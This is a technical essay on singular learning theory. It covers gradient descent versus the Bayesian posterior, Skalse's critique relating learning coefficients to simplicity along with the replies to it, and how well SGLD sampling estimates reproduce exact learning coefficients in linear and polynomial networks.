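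One answer to the first objection is that asymptotic formulas, including the classical Laplace approximation behind BIC, often work long before any guarantee applies. Vaintrob grants that worst-case bounds do not settle the question. The formulas do work for the normal mixture, but that model has three parameters. The second objection is harder to answer for large networks, because it concerns the shape of real weight matrices as well as the amount of data. It doesn't change the exact values of λ, but it limits their use as predictions for trained networks unless someone shows that the network's true function is close enough to a singular one at the n in question. The induced prior remains meaningful either way, because its mass within about 1/√n of a function can be calculated without taking a limit.

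### Training by gradient descent

The odds so far describe a posterior. Gradient descent instead follows the slope of the loss from a starting point to one solution, so its odds can differ. In the two-solution example with c = θ³, suppose we train θ on the average loss, in steps small enough not to jump over the hump in the loss at c = 1/2. Every start with θ below 0.794, the cube root of 1/2, leads to the zero function, and every start above it leads to max(0, −x). If the starting point is uniform between −2 and 2, the odds for the zero function are about 2.3 to 1, whatever the number of data points. The posterior odds are 25 to 1 at 1,000 data points and 250 to 1 at a million.

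With suitable noise added to the steps, the process eventually samples from the posterior, but this gap closes slowly because the process has to cross the hump, where nK = n/32. The waiting time grows roughly like e^(n/32), which is about 4·10¹³ at 1,000 points.

The claim that training favours the same solutions as the posterior is empirical. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) hypothesizes that stochastic gradient descent prefers the same solutions as the posterior, and that later training steps correspond to larger n. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses the trade-off between loss and learning coefficient to explain why one kind of solution appears during training and later gives way to another. Its analysis assumes that the lower-order terms of the two solutions' free energies cancel, and it attributes the behaviour of training to a principle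 that is still unknown.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a more specific claim, that the time a network takes to move from one solution to another depends exponentially on the change in free energy. He trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them showed grokking, a late switch from memorizing the training examples to solving the task. Their switching times varied with the free energy in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak. In a second experiment, with 60 very small networks that compress several features into a few dimensions, the direction of the trend depended on how he detected the transitions, and he calls the result inconclusive. Both experiments concern the timing of a switch and rely on estimated learning coefficients, so they are weak evidence for or against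 the claim that training ends at the solution the posterior favours.

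## Can a parametrization make the more complicated function the cheaper one?

In the two-solution example of the previous section, storing 1 − c rather than c as a cube made the posterior prefer max(0, −x) to the zero function, although most people would call the zero function simpler. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues from this possibility that the theory cannot explain why neural networks predict well, because it does not imply that functions with low learning coefficients are simple.

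### Skalse's argument

A large network can usually fit its training data with many different functions, most of which would do badly on new data. Trained networks still tend to do well on new data. Skalse concludes that they have an inductive bias towards simple functions, meaning that, among the functions that fit the data, training tends to produce simple ones.

Skalse accepts the theorem that the posterior favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, but rejects the step from a low coefficient to a simple function. Some introductions to singular learning theory suggest this step because a low coefficient means fewer effective parameters, which sounds like a simpler function, and simpler functions tend to predict better. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over weights and its parameter-function map, and the theorems hold for almost any choice of the two. They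 guarantee good predictions relative to the model's prior over functions, which helps only if that prior matches the problems people want to solve.

His example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree 4:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The training data consist of one point, x = 1 with y = 1, which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because the weights around it can move in more directions without changing the function. On his account, the model is therefore biased toward the most complicated of the five functions, even though the constant is intuitively the best guess.

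### Checking the example

Suppose first that the inputs are spread over an interval, so that the data determine the whole polynomial, and that every weight lies between −2 and 2. Then K is within constant factors of the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. No two coefficients share a weight, so the addition rule applies. A coefficient stored as a product of weights contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not its true value is zero. So λ is 5/2 for all five functions, and for every other polynomial in the interior of the model's range.

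A nonzero coefficient has multiplicity 1, and a zero coefficient stored as a product of L weights has multiplicity L. The total multiplicity m is 1 plus the sum of (multiplicity − 1) over the coefficients. If the true function is x⁴, the zero coefficients are products of two, three, four and five weights, so m = 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11. If it is the constant, they are products of one, two, three and four weights, so m = 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7.

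| True function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 |

So x⁴ is favored over the constant, as Skalse says, but the two differ only in the power of log n. At θ₁ = 1 with all other weights zero, any one of the other 14 weights can change without affecting the function. Counting all 14 as free directions gives the wrong answer, because each of the four products needs at least one zero, so at most ten weights can change together. The constant also has ten free directions, four of them within the product of five weights that has to equal 1. Both functions therefore leave five conditions, which gives a learning coefficient of 5/2.

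The advantage of x⁴ is still noticeable. The weights induce a prior on polynomials, and we can compare the prior probability that every coefficient lies within 0.001 of its value in each function, roughly the precision that a million data points give. The coefficients of x, x² and x³ cancel, so the ratio is the probability that the constant term is within 0.001 of zero, 0.0229, divided by the probability that it is within 0.001 of one, 0.00019. The model therefore puts about 120 times as much prior probability near x⁴ as near 1. The factor (log n)⁴ would give a ratio of 36,000.

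Skalse originally published the model with the products in the opposite order, so that the constant had one weight and x⁴ had five. A commenter pointed out that the constant then had 14 free directions, and Skalse replied that he had put the parameters the wrong way around. In the original version, λ is also 5/2 for all five functions, and the multiplicities run from 11 for the constant down to 7 for x⁴.

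With only the input x = 1, K depends on a single quantity, the sum of the five coefficients:

K = ½(θ₁ + θ₂θ₃ + θ₄θ₅θ₆ + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1)²

Changing θ₁ always changes this sum at the same rate. The perfect fits therefore form a smooth surface of dimension 14, and K grows quadratically away from it. The local learning coefficient λ is 1/2, with m = 1, at every perfect fit in the interior, whichever of the five functions it computes. Repeating the observation at x = 1 any number of times doesn't change λ or m, so we can't tell from them which function has the highest posterior probability.

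In Skalse's model, the induced prior favours the more complicated function. Once the data have fixed f(1) = 1, polynomials near x⁴ have about 17 times as much posterior probability as polynomials near 1, where "near" means that the other four coefficients are within 0.1 of zero. However, this preference is part of the bounded term of the free energy, so it doesn't grow with n. Each group also has less than 1% of the posterior, and most of the rest goes to polynomials with several sizeable coefficients.

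### Powers instead of products

Skalse's general point still holds if we replace the products with powers, which do lower λ at zero. For example, suppose two models represent functions of the form a + bx⁴, one as θ₀³ + θ₄x⁴ and the other as θ₀ + θ₄³x⁴. In each model, the plain weight ranges from −2 to 2 and the cubed weight from −∛2 to ∛2 (about ±1.26), so both models compute exactly the functions with a and b between −2 and 2. The inputs are again spread over an interval. A coefficient stored as a cube contributes 1/6 to λ if its true value is zero, and every other coefficient contributes 1/2.

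| True function | λ with θ₀³ + θ₄x⁴ | λ with θ₀ + θ₄³x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| x⁴ | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 + x⁴ | 1 | 1 |

The learning coefficients of 1 and x⁴ swap when the cube moves from one polynomial coefficient to the other. If the constant function generates the data, the model with θ₄³ assigns the data a higher probability than the other model by a factor that grows like n^(1/3), which is 100 at a million data points, up to a constant. If x⁴ generates the data, the other model has the advantage.

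Each of these functions has a single perfect fit in both models, so the solution always has codimension 2. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls the codimension of a set of solutions its complexity and distinguishes it from robustness. It proves that, of two sets with equal complexity, the more robust one has the lower local coefficient. In the model with θ₀³, x⁴ has the lower coefficient because it is more robust, with a loss that grows only like θ₀⁶ in one direction.

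Five weights are enough to produce the ordering that Skalse described. Take

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂³x³ + θ₃⁵x² + θ₄⁷x + θ₅⁹

Odd powers can be positive or negative, so the model can still compute polynomials with coefficients of either sign. When the true function is xʲ, the nonzero coefficient contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ, and each zero coefficient contributes 1/(2k), where k is the power to which its parameter is raised. λ is 1.34 for the constant, 1.32 for x, 1.29 for x², 1.23 for x³ and 0.89 for x⁴. At a million data points, λ log n is 18.5 for the constant and 12.3 for x⁴.

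The same trick works for any target polynomial, however irregular. If the target has coefficients c₀*, …, c₄* and the model stores each coefficient as cᵢ = cᵢ* + θᵢᵏ with k odd, then λ = 5/(2k) at the target, which is 0.28 for k = 9. A polynomial that differs from the target in every coefficient has λ = 5/2.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that in a regular (non-singular) model, the excess code length is the same to leading order whatever distribution generated the data. In a singular model, it can differ between functions, and the parametrization determines which functions get shorter codes.

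### Replies from Murfet and Foré

In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet replied that Skalse was comparing two notions of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length doesn't depend on any statistical model, and changing the programming language changes it by at most a constant. The local learning coefficient measures how much information it takes to represent a distribution with the parameters of one particular model. Murfet describes it as the information needed, with each new sample, to refine weights that are already almost right.

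By the volume law, each refinement lowers the logarithm of the volume by about λ/n. In the model with θ₀³, at 1,000 data points, the next refinement lowers it by 0.001 near the constant function and by 0.00067 near x⁴. Murfet could easily imagine a model in which refinement lowers it only slightly near x² but by a large amount near the zero function. The power models above are of this kind, so he and Skalse do not disagree about the mathematics, as Skalse observed.

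Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed Skalse's premise that the theory "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map". By Watanabe's definition, λ depends on both. Skalse's polynomial model can serve as a counterexample only because the theory accounts for its unusual map. Foré added that the λ/n formula for the expected extra loss is itself a statement about generalization. He contrasted λ with the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many labellings a class of functions can produce. The VC dimension depends only on the class of functions and gives worst-case guarantees, whereas λ gives the average case for a particular true distribution.

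Foré is right about the definition, and Skalse agrees in the same discussion that the same function can have a high or a low coefficient depending on the architecture. His premise makes sense as a claim about the general theorems. They turn a known λ into a prediction, but we have to calculate λ for each architecture before we can use them to predict which functions it favours. The shape of the prior usually doesn't change λ, but it entirely determines the result in Skalse's case of a single data point.

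Murfet then divided the puzzle of generalization into two questions. The first is how models with far more parameters than data points can predict well at all, when classical model selection would penalize them heavily. He thought singular learning theory came close to answering this, with caveats about whether the limit of infinite data is appropriate, the gap between the posterior and gradient descent, and some technical assumptions. The second is why neural networks in particular predict well on the data people actually use, and he said the existing results were far from answering it. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better, and added a note to the post that directs readers to the exchange and says Murfet had clarified his point.

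The two still differed over how much the theory contributes to the unanswered question. For a single network drawn from the posterior, Watanabe's results give an expected loss of

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best fit and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the fit to individual data points varies across the posterior. Murfet considers it progress to have reduced the question to why these three numbers are small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse agrees that the reduction is relevant, but thinks that studying the parameter-function map directly leads to an answer sooner. On his account, the share of weight settings that compute a function falls exponentially with its complexity, and training resembles drawing at random from the settings that fit the data. If so, low-complexity functions win without any mention of λ.

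### How far a short formula can go

One commenter gave an argument that limits how perverse a parametrization can be. To describe a function, we can describe the parameter-function map and then point to the region of weights that computes the function. If the region has a share p of the prior, pointing to it takes about log₂(1/p) bits, because each bit halves the space. The Kolmogorov complexity of the function, C(f), is the length of its shortest description, so

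C(f) ≤ (length of the description of the map) + log₂(1/p) + constant

A map with a short description cannot give a large share to a function that takes many bits to describe. With continuous weights, this argument requires rounding functions to some finite precision. Skalse's model is consistent with this limit, since x⁴ takes barely more bits to describe than 1. The construction that favours an arbitrary polynomial is also consistent with it, because its map contains the numbers c₀*, …, c₄*. If these have 20 digits each, the map's description must include 100 digits.

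The bound is one-sided, so it does not guarantee a simple function a large share. The commenter notes that maps with short descriptions, such as ordinary polynomial fits, can give many simple functions a very small share. The commenter thinks the real question is why this happens to fewer simple functions in neural networks than in other models, and finds no answer in either Skalse's account or singular learning theory.

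### Parametrizations that people use

Several commenters called the polynomial example pathological. One argued that its symmetries are the same at every point of the weight space, while a neural network has additional redundancies at particular functions. For example, when two neighbouring line segments of a one-input ReLU network have the same slope, the kink between them disappears, and the unit that made it can move its kink along the line without changing the output. By this argument, simpler functions would have more such redundancies. The calculation above supports the claim about the polynomial example, since λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in Skalse's model and only m varies. The objection doesn't apply to the power models, because their flat directions appear only where a coefficient is zero. Skalse agreed that his example was cherry-picked and that low λ almost certainly goes with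 simplicity in neural networks, but he insisted that this is an additional assumption and does not follow from the theorems.

The exact values in the earlier sections partly support the assumption that more complicated functions have larger λ. In a tanh network with two hidden units, λ is 2/3 for the zero function, 5/4 for tanh(x), which needs one unit, and 2 for a function that needs two different units. In a linear network, λ rises with the rank of the true map. In both cases, λ increases with how much of the network the function needs.

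The learning coefficient λ can be lower for a function that is harder to describe. In a deep linear network with four 4×4 matrices, a rank-one map with arbitrary entries has λ = 6.5. The identity map, which copies its input to its output, has rank 4 and λ = 8, the same as a random 4×4 matrix. A person would call copying the input simpler than applying a rank-one map with 20-digit entries, but the network learns the rank-one map from fewer data points.

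Adding a skip connection around the four matrices, a standard change of architecture, can reverse the ordering. The network then computes x + W₄W₃W₂W₁x. It can still compute every 4×4 map, but the product of the matrices now has to equal the true map minus the identity. Copying the input therefore requires a product of zero, while outputting zero for every input requires a product of minus the identity, which has full rank.

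| True map | λ without skip connection | λ with skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 8 |
| Typical rank-one map | 6.5 | 8 |
| Identity | 8 | 5 |
| Typical map of full rank | 8 | 8 |

This is the same swap as in the power models, in an architecture close to ones people use. Both the zero map and the identity are simple, and the skip connection determines which has the lower learning coefficient. If the data come from the identity map, the network with the skip connection assigns them a higher probability than the network without it, by a factor that grows like n³.

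One commenter hoped that such differences between architectures might be minor, and conjectured that the learning coefficients of two model classes are related in a similar way to Kolmogorov complexities, which change by at most a constant when the programming language changes. Skalse replied that, for bounded weights, such a relation holds trivially, because λ has a largest and a smallest value in each class. The table shows that two architectures can rank functions in different orders even when they compute the same functions, so the more useful version of the conjecture, in which the order would at least stay the same, is false.

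Kolmogorov complexity may be more closely related to other properties of a network, such as the size of its weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) relates a function's complexity to the smallest weights, measured in a suitable norm, with which a network can compute it. For complex functions, this minimum norm grows roughly like the complexity divided by its logarithm. But in the free energy formula, the size of the weights at a perfect fit affects only the prior density there, and so only the bounded term.

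For larger nonlinear networks, which functions get low coefficients is an empirical question. *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT* reports that in networks that learn modular addition, the local coefficient closely matches the known complexity of both the memorizing and the generalizing solutions. This result covers one task, whose solutions researchers already understood. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that the singularity-based account breaks down even for a two-layer network that learns the zero function, where simplicity and a low coefficient should most easily go together.

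Murfet told Filan in 2024 that if two solutions are close together in weight space, such as two ways of accommodating one more feature of the data, their learning coefficients λ predict which one has the higher posterior probability. An experiment can then check whether training reaches the same one. If the solutions are far apart, he thinks it may be very difficult to predict the result of training from the posterior, because the result depends on the whole path that training takes.

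## Do sampling estimates reproduce the exact values?

Exact learning coefficients are known only for small networks, linear networks and a few other families. For larger networks, researchers estimate the local coefficient by sampling weights near a trained solution. They can check these estimates only on networks whose exact coefficients are known.

### From a rise in loss to a coefficient

Suppose that near a solution w* the volume law is exactly V(δ) = c·δ^λ, and that we draw weights with probability proportional to exp(−tK(w)) for a large t. Then tK follows a gamma distribution with mean λ. If K = w², for example, the weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2t), so the mean of tK is λ = 1/2. We can therefore get λ from the average loss without measuring a volume.

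Lau and colleagues turn this into a procedure that works for large networks:

1. Take the trained weights w* and record their loss L_n(w*) on the n training examples.
2. Define a distribution over nearby weights, proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²). The second term pulls the weights back towards w*. They set β to 1/log n, the value at which, by a result of Watanabe's, the average of nL_n matches the free energy to leading order.
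3. Draw samples from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss of a small batch of examples and slightly towards w*, then adds Gaussian noise whose variance is the step size ε.
4. Discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, and compute λ̂ = nβ · (average loss − L_n(w*)).

Therefore t is n/log n, or about 72,000 for a million examples. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, because the batch loss that gives the gradient also serves as an estimate of L_n. But with small batches, the samples are no longer guaranteed to come from the intended distribution.

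*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) calls the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the weights do not spread out in the available time and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the chain of samples diverges. Furman and Lau recommend keeping the acceptance probability, which an exact sampler would use to reject numerically bad steps, between 0.9 and 0.95. Their printed advice for values outside this range is reversed, because a low probability means the step should be smaller. They also recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

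### Deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights

Aoyagi's formula gives the exact learning coefficient of a deep linear network of any size, so these networks are the natural test for sampling estimates. Furman and Lau drew networks at random in six size classes. Networks in the smallest class have about 1,000 weights, in 2 to 5 layers of 5 to 50 units, and those in the largest have about 100 million, in up to 40 layers of 500 to 3,000 units. Each weight matrix had a 50% chance of being reduced to a random rank. The training outputs contained no noise.

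They tuned the sampler separately for each class. From the smallest class to the largest, the step size falls from 5·10⁻⁷ to 2·10⁻⁸ and the chain grows from 10,000 to 50,000 steps. They used only the last tenth of each chain. In their plots, the estimates follow the formula across the whole range, both at the true weights and at weights found by ordinary training. Lau and colleagues report the same comparison with the same result.

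Some chains diverged, so the agreement applies only to the runs that finished. The four smallest classes have 99 or 100 runs each, but the largest has 54, partly because computing time was limited.

The test also compares two different quantities, because the estimator measures the local coefficient at one perfect fit, while Aoyagi's formula gives the global one. Furman and Lau expect the two to be close but say they are not certain. The rules for linear networks show how large the gap can be. Take three 100×100 matrices, one of rank 50 and the others invertible. As in the earlier example with one zero matrix among invertible ones, the local coefficient is that of a single matrix, here 5,000. The global coefficient for a map of rank 50 is 4,583.5. An estimate equal to Aoyagi's value would therefore be 8% too low for the local coefficient, an error too small to see on a logarithmic plot that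 spans several orders of magnitude.

For nonlinear networks, Furman and Lau could only compare one sampler with another. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower method that uses the full data set and rejects bad steps, for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. So small batches did little harm there. But both methods used the same step size and the same formula for λ̂, so an error in either of these would affect both estimates.

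### Polynomial networks that repeat one matrix

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran the estimator on their two-parameter polynomial networks, whose exact coefficients they had already computed. They used γ = 1, a step size of 10⁻⁵, and five chains with T = 10,000 throughout. These are the estimates, with the error relative to the exact value in brackets. A dash marks a run that became numerically unstable.

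| Activation power r | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 (9.7%) | 0.154 (38.4%) | 0.038 (64.5%) | 0.014 (72.0%) | 0.006 (75.2%) |
| 3 | 0.677 (9.7%) | 0.081 (56.8%) | 0.025 (56.7%) | 0.007 (62.7%) | – |
| 4 | 0.677 (9.7%) | 0.093 (38.0%) | 0.019 (46.8%) | – | – |

Every estimate is below the exact value. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that SGLD is known to be sensitive to its settings and that they did not vary them, so the table shows results from an untuned sampler.

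The settings probably explain much of the error. Each step adds noise with variance 10⁻⁵, so if T counts steps, the noise moves each parameter by about √0.1 ≈ 0.32 over a whole chain. The distance a chain has to cover depends on the depth. If nβ = 1,000, then along the flattest line through the origin, θ₂ = −θ₁, nβK reaches 1 at about θ₁ = 0.14 at depth 1, well within the chain's range. At depth 5 with r = 2, K grows like the 62nd power of the size of the matrix, and nβK stays below 1 until θ₁ is about 0.7. Spreading that far takes about 50,000 steps, so most chains stop before they get there and their loss rises by almost nothing.

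Deep linear networks are easier in this respect. Near a typical perfect fit, their loss is a sum of squares, and a sampler has to move only a short distance before each square noticeably affects the loss. Accurate estimates on linear networks are therefore weak evidence that sampling will be accurate on networks whose low coefficient comes from very flat directions.

### Assembling the coefficient without sampling

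*Measuring Dead Directions* recovered the exact values for products of separate weights with a method that needs no sampling. Shirodkar also applies the method to sums of monomials that share no weights, where it adds the terms' contributions. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁶, it gives the exact λ of 5/12. In all, the method reproduces λ and m on twelve constructed cases.

The method fails on all five of the wider linear networks that Shirodkar tried, with the zero map as the true function:

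| Layer widths | Exact λ | Assembled λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 3/2 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5/2 | 6 |
| 4, 2, 4 | 7/2 | 8 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 7/2 | 9 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 1/2 |

With two matrices, the method treats every weight as independent and returns half the parameter count. With three, it puts all 16 weights into a single crossing and returns 1/2. Both values are wrong because each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, and the sets of perfect fits cross along combinations of weights rather than single weights.

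For these networks Shirodkar offers two fallbacks. One is a pair of bounds, which for widths 2, 2, 2 are 1/4 and 2. The other uses the scans to identify the network as a matrix product and find its depth, then inserts the widths into Aoyagi's formula. This necessarily gives the exact value in all five cases, because the exact values come from the same formula.

Shirodkar also finds that SGLD settings carry over poorly from one network to another. For a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the settings chosen from 25 combinations gave an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2. The same settings on a network with a different activation gave 157 ± 57, and the chains gave inconsistent results. Even with settings tuned for each network, only 11 of 18 checkpoints gave a usable result. The others had inconsistent chains or a negative estimate, which is impossible for a learning coefficient. An estimate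 turns negative when the samples reach a lower loss than the starting weights, which means the starting weights were not at a minimum.

### Comparing architectures when the error changes with depth

In the polynomial networks, the estimates fall with depth as the exact values do, but by a larger factor. For r = 2, the exact coefficient drops by a factor of 31 between depth 1 and depth 5, while the estimate drops by a factor of about 113. When the exact values lie closer together, the error can reverse their order. At depth 2, the exact coefficient is 0.1875 for r = 3 and 0.150 for r = 4, but the estimates are 0.081 and 0.093.

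A better sampler would not remove the whole problem, because the estimator has a bias of its own at finite n. If the volume law contains a logarithm, the average of tK is about λ − (m − 1)/log t instead of λ. The product of L separate weights shows the effect clearly, since λ is 1/2 at every L and only the multiplicity changes. For a true slope of zero, weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a million noiseless data points, a perfect sampler would return these values:

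| Number of weights in the product | Exact λ | m | Estimate from a perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.344 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 5 | 0.212 |

Depth does not change the learning coefficient of these networks, but the sampling estimates would suggest that it more than halves it. The estimates do reflect a real difference at finite sample sizes. Each estimate equals the rate at which the free energy grows with log n at about n/log n data points, and at that sample size the free energy grows more slowly for the deeper product. The difference shrinks very slowly with more data. For five weights, the estimate would come within 10% of the exact value of 1/2 only at about 10³⁶ data points.

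Furman and Lau's test on large linear networks could not have revealed this bias. In their largest class, every layer has at least 500 units, so λ is at least 62,000, while the logarithm lowers the estimate by less than 40 to leading order.

Comparisons within one architecture are safer, because much of the error is shared. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier with no known exact coefficient, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all went with lower estimates and better test accuracy. Furman and Lau tracked the estimate as individual linear networks trained, and it rose each time the loss dropped. This fits the exact result that λ grows with the rank of the map, because these networks learn a map of higher rank at each drop. But training can move a network into a flatter region where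 the same estimator settings give a larger error.

When the estimates for two architectures differ, we need to check whether the sampling error differs too. One option is to run the same settings on exactly solved networks of both shapes, such as linear networks with the same widths, and see whether the errors match. This check misses any error that the activation function adds. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest another check. If we freeze all but two weights of a larger network, their algorithm can calculate the exact coefficient for the remaining two, provided that the loss can be replaced by a polynomial. We can then compare that value with a sampling estimate for the same two weights.
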